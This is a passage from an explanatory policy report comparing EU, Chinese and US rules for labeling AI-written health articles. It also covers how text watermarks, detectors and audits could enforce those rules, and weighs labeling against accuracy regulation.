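The skimmed article fails this test and needs a label. If a pharmacist had checked each interaction, the publisher could have left the label off. If a general editor had carefully compared the article with official drug leaflets, that might count as editorial control, because the guidelines require subject knowledge only for human review.

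The second condition could exclude anonymous content farms, because under the guidelines the responsible person or company should publish its identity and contact details.

The duty covers more than websites. The guidelines give the example of an AI-generated, self-published book on climate change that nobody competent has reviewed, and the same reasoning would apply to a herbal remedy book. The duty doesn't cover a chatbot's answer to a single user, because that isn't published text. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* also excludes people who use AI privately, unless they regularly earn money from that use. Articles published before August 2, 2026, don't need a label either, so most of the machine text already online is exempt.

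The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A health website with a turnover of €1 million could therefore face a fine of up to €30,000.

### The Digital Omnibus and the code of practice

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, changed little about the rules for AI-written text. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24 and took effect three days later. The version on the Council of the EU's website (2026) gave AI systems on the market before August 2 until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output, but gave publishers no extra time to add labels. It also extended the lower cap on fines to companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized.

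The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes one way to comply. Publishers who sign it agree to use a label that prominently shows the letters "AI", for example above the text or near the headline. They may use a free EU icon or design their own. According to the code, the label indicates a text's origin, not its trustworthiness.

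Publishers who rely on the exception must identify who holds editorial responsibility and describe how they organize their reviews, but they don't have to document each review. Media companies that already follow professional standards can keep their existing procedures. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) notes that signing the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, and that the exception will be most useful to organizations that can document a real editorial process.

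The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and 192 to the section on labeling. The labeling signatories include Lufthansa, Bulgari and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites, but not WebMD, Healthline or the Mayo Clinic. Organizations that don't sign still have to obey the law, and the Commission says they must show that their own measures are adequate.

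### China's labeling measures

China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on September 1, 2025 and cover text as well as images, audio and video. AI services must add a visible label at the beginning or end of the text, or at a suitable point within it, and a hidden label in the file's metadata, which readers don't normally see. Anyone who posts AI-generated content on an online platform must declare it.

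Platforms must also check whether content is AI-generated. If a platform finds the hidden label, it must tell readers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds only the user's declaration, it must say that the content may be AI-generated. If it finds only other traces of AI, it must mark the content as suspected of being AI-generated. The red notice that Lin and Zhang tested on Weibo-style posts resembled these warnings.

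Unlike the EU, China makes no exception for text that a person has reviewed, so an AI-written article on painkillers would need a label on a Chinese platform even if a pharmacist had corrected every line. An AI service can provide text without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labeling, but the service must keep a record for at least six months. China's labeling rules leave penalties to existing laws.

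### State laws in the United States

Since January 1, 2025, California's Assembly Bill 3030 has required health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when they use generative AI to write to them about their health, and to explain how to reach a human (AGORA, *California Assembly Bill 3030*, 2024). In a letter or email, the notice must appear prominently at the beginning. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as are those that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed.

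If a clinic emails a patient a machine-written note saying that she shouldn't take ibuprofen with her blood thinner, California's law requires a disclaimer unless a licensed provider has reviewed the note. The law doesn't seem to apply if the clinic publishes the same advice as a general article on its website, because the article isn't about a particular patient's health. In August 2026, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still described the law as covering patient communications.

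The law also doesn't directly regulate what the messages say, as LexBlog points out. A clinic could send dangerously wrong advice with a proper disclaimer without breaking this law, though it might break others.

The California AI Transparency Act doesn't help readers of health articles. It became operative on August 2, 2026, and applies to AI services with more than one million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). These services must put hidden disclosures in their output, let users add visible ones, and provide a free detection tool.

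An early version of the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* would have let people check text with that tool. Lawmakers later removed "text" from the law's duties but left it in the definition of a generative AI system, LexBlog reports. The National Law Review also reports that the disclosure duties cover images, video and audio but not text. If the painkiller article came with an AI-generated photograph of pills, the photograph would need a hidden disclosure but the medical advice would not. The law may soon change because legislators are already considering amendments, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

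Since January 2026, Texas has required health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment, but this requirement does not cover published articles. No US federal law appears to require a label on AI-written health articles.

### Amazon, health websites and medical journals

Amazon has required authors who self-publish through its Kindle service to declare AI-generated content since September 2023. It counts text as AI-generated if an AI tool wrote it, even if the author edited it heavily. Authors who write a book themselves and use AI only to edit it don't have to declare anything. Amazon doesn't show the declarations to buyers, so someone choosing between two guides to drug interactions can't tell whether either was declared AI-generated. The company can still use the declarations to check books itself.

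Health websites set their own policies, and no shared standard binds them. A site might promise that a doctor reviews every article, but readers usually can't verify that.

Medical journals have more consistent rules. Since 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, has asked authors to disclose AI use when they submit a paper. If AI helped with the writing, they should describe that help in the acknowledgments. They can't list a chatbot as an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. *JAMA* and its sister journals ask for details such as the tool's name and version and how the authors used it, but exempt basic grammar and spelling checkers.

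Disclosures of AI use appear at the end of a paper or in its methods section, where a patient who reads only the abstract won't see them. Wolfrath and colleagues found that authors in *JAMA Network Open* often don't disclose AI use at all.

Applied to the painkiller article, the rules lead to very different results:

| Where the advice appears | Rule | Should readers see a label? |
| --- | --- | --- |
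| Website covered by EU law | AI Act, Article 50(4) | Yes, because a skim isn't a proper review |
| Chinese social platform | Labeling measures of 2025 | Yes, even after expert review |
| Californian health website | None that covers text | No |
| Email from a Californian clinic to a patient | Assembly Bill 3030 | Yes, unless a licensed provider reviewed it |
| Self-published Kindle book sold in the US | Amazon's declaration rule | No, only Amazon knows |
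| Medical journal | Journal's disclosure policy | Only in the acknowledgments or methods |

A website can fall under more than one of these rules. The AI Act can apply to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems, so an American health site with many European readers may have to add labels. It could show the labels only to European visitors.

### How a text watermark works

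To enforce the EU rule, an authority has to show that a model wrote the text and that nobody reviewed it properly. Watermarks can help only with the first of these.

A *text watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In a well-known method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, software sorts the possible next words into a "green" and a "red" group at every step, using a secret key and the word before. It then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green word. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green words. If the groups are equally large, about half the words in human text will be green by chance. The test is:

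z = (G − 0.5T) / √(0.25T)

T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and z is how many standard deviations G is above the number expected by chance. If a watermark raises the green share from 50% to 70%, a text of 200 tokens has 140 green ones instead of 100, so z is 40/7.07, or 5.7. About one in 130 million human-written texts would score that high.

Editing weakens the signal. If only half of the tokens still carry it after editing, the green share falls to 60% and z drops to 2.8. About one in 350 human-written texts scores that high, so a scan of a million pages would produce thousands of false alarms. Replacing one word can also spoil the signal in the next, because the groups depend on the previous word.

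Watermarks survive editing better in longer texts. An 800-token article with the same amount of editing would still score 5.7. But if the publisher uses a second model without a watermark to rewrite the whole article, almost none of the pattern remains.

Watermarks may be weaker in medical text than in a story, because watermarking software can change only words that have good substitutes, and a drug's name or maximum dose has none.

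The EU code requires signatories to watermark text longer than 200 tokens, although by the code's own account the watermark may be less reliable than in very long text. Watermarks should survive paraphrasing and repeated translation as far as technically feasible. Because a weak signal could mislead people, companies may limit the text detection tool to verified experts such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers. Ordinary readers may therefore be unable to check an article themselves.

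Each company has its own watermark, so an inspector may need several tools to check one page. Signatories have until February 2, 2027 to make their detection tools work together. Downloadable models are a harder problem because someone who runs one on their own computer may be able to switch off the watermark.

### Detectors, records and audits

Detectors such as Pangram can flag text as AI-written without a watermark. A flag is a good reason to ask a publisher questions but weak proof on its own. Detectors are optional under the EU code because its drafters didn't consider them mature enough to meet the legal requirements.

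Records of origin can be more conclusive. PDF and Word files can carry digitally signed metadata that identifies their content as AI-generated. Plain text can't carry this metadata, so it is lost when an editor copies a draft from a chat window into a website. The code also permits, but doesn't require, AI companies to store their output and let inspectors search it for matching passages. This would identify an unedited article with near certainty, but the company would have to keep a lot of its customers' writing, some of it private.

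None of these methods can show whether a pharmacist checked the article. An inspector would need the publisher's records, such as successive drafts, the reviewer's comments or an invoice for the work. The EU code is weakest here because a publisher can satisfy it with a general description of how it organizes reviews, without any evidence about the painkiller article.

An audit could get around this problem. An inspector could run a detector on a site's health articles, pick 50 flagged articles that have no label, and ask who reviewed each one. If the site published 500 articles in one week and employs one part-time medical reviewer, the reviews must have been superficial. Clear errors in the articles would be further evidence.

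### Enforcement so far

There seems to be no public record of a fine under Article 50 for unlabeled text of any kind. The rule is only four months old, so the lack of fines is weak evidence of how strictly authorities will apply it. National market surveillance authorities handle most cases, and they can act on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. A patient group that found unlabeled machine text on a health site could ask for an investigation.

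California's two medical boards have authority over doctors who break Assembly Bill 3030, while other state rules apply to clinics and hospitals. JD Supra's *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* reports that the boards expected to create an online complaint process but hadn't said when. No penalty seems to be publicly known. Violations are hard to notice because a patient who receives an email without a disclaimer has no reason to suspect that a machine wrote it.

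In April 2025, China's internet regulator began a national campaign against the misuse of AI, whose targets included missing labels.

### Should every machine-written text have a label?

Requiring a label on all machine-written text, as China does, is the simplest rule to enforce because inspectors only have to prove that a model wrote the text. They do not have to judge how carefully a person reviewed it. Labels would also make harm easier to investigate, since a doctor who suspected that an article had misled a patient could see whether AI had written it.

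An AI label doesn't show whether health text is accurate. In experiments, AI labels have lowered trust in accurate advice, and a hospital that carefully checks its AI-written leaflets would have to display the same warning as a content farm. If half of new articles carried the label, readers might stop noticing it. A universal rule would also have to separate machine-written text from AI-assisted text, and the line between them is blurry.

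### Labels only for unreviewed text

The EU's exception for reviewed text addresses some of these objections. Publishers who expect a label to reduce readers' trust have a reason to pay for a review. If fact-checking costs $100 per article, a clinic that publishes 20 articles a year could avoid labels for about $2,000 a year. A content farm with 10,000 articles would have to spend $1 million, so it would probably either add the labels or break the law. If everyone complied, an AI label on a health article would mean that nobody had properly checked it.

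The fines may be too small to make websites comply. For a health website with a turnover of €1 million, reviewing 1,000 articles a year at €100 each would cost €100,000, more than three times the maximum fine of €30,000. The site could comply for far less by labeling the articles, so the rule depends on authorities catching enough of the sites that neither review nor label.

Readers also wouldn't know whether a missing label meant that a person wrote the article, that an expert reviewed the machine's draft or that the publisher ignored the rule. The rule doesn't cover unreviewed human writing either. A supplement seller who personally writes a false claim about curing diabetes doesn't need a label, although the claim is just as dangerous as a machine-written one.

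### Regulating accuracy instead

Some people prefer rules about accuracy to rules about disclosure, because a wrong dose harms a patient equally whoever wrote it, and a rule against false health claims doesn't require anyone to prove authorship. Many countries already have such rules for advertising. In the United States, for example, companies that sell supplements need evidence for the health claims they make.

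Extending these rules to all health articles would be much harder. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a US appeals court ruled that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia had no duty to check the book's accuracy. Two people had relied on it to pick mushrooms and needed liver transplants after eating them. A 2022 California law let the state discipline doctors who gave patients false information about COVID-19. A federal judge blocked it within months because its definition of misinformation was too vague, and the legislature repealed it the next year.

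Experts also often disagree about what is accurate, as the cancer specialists in Smick and colleagues' study did. A regulator could act against a tenfold overdose or a nonexistent treatment, but would have trouble with misleading emphasis or missing caveats, which are common in machine-written health text.

Accuracy rules and labeling can work together. Accuracy rules suit clear falsehoods, particularly those that help sell a product, while labels on unreviewed text can warn readers about errors that no regulator will examine.

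The EU could make its exception much easier to check by requiring publishers of health articles to record each reviewer's name and qualifications and the date of the review. This would take a few minutes per article. Newspapers might object that the state shouldn't inspect their editorial work, and the code of practice protects editorial independence. Limiting the requirement to machine-written medical advice would reduce that concern, because the rule wouldn't affect political reporting or expose journalists' sources.
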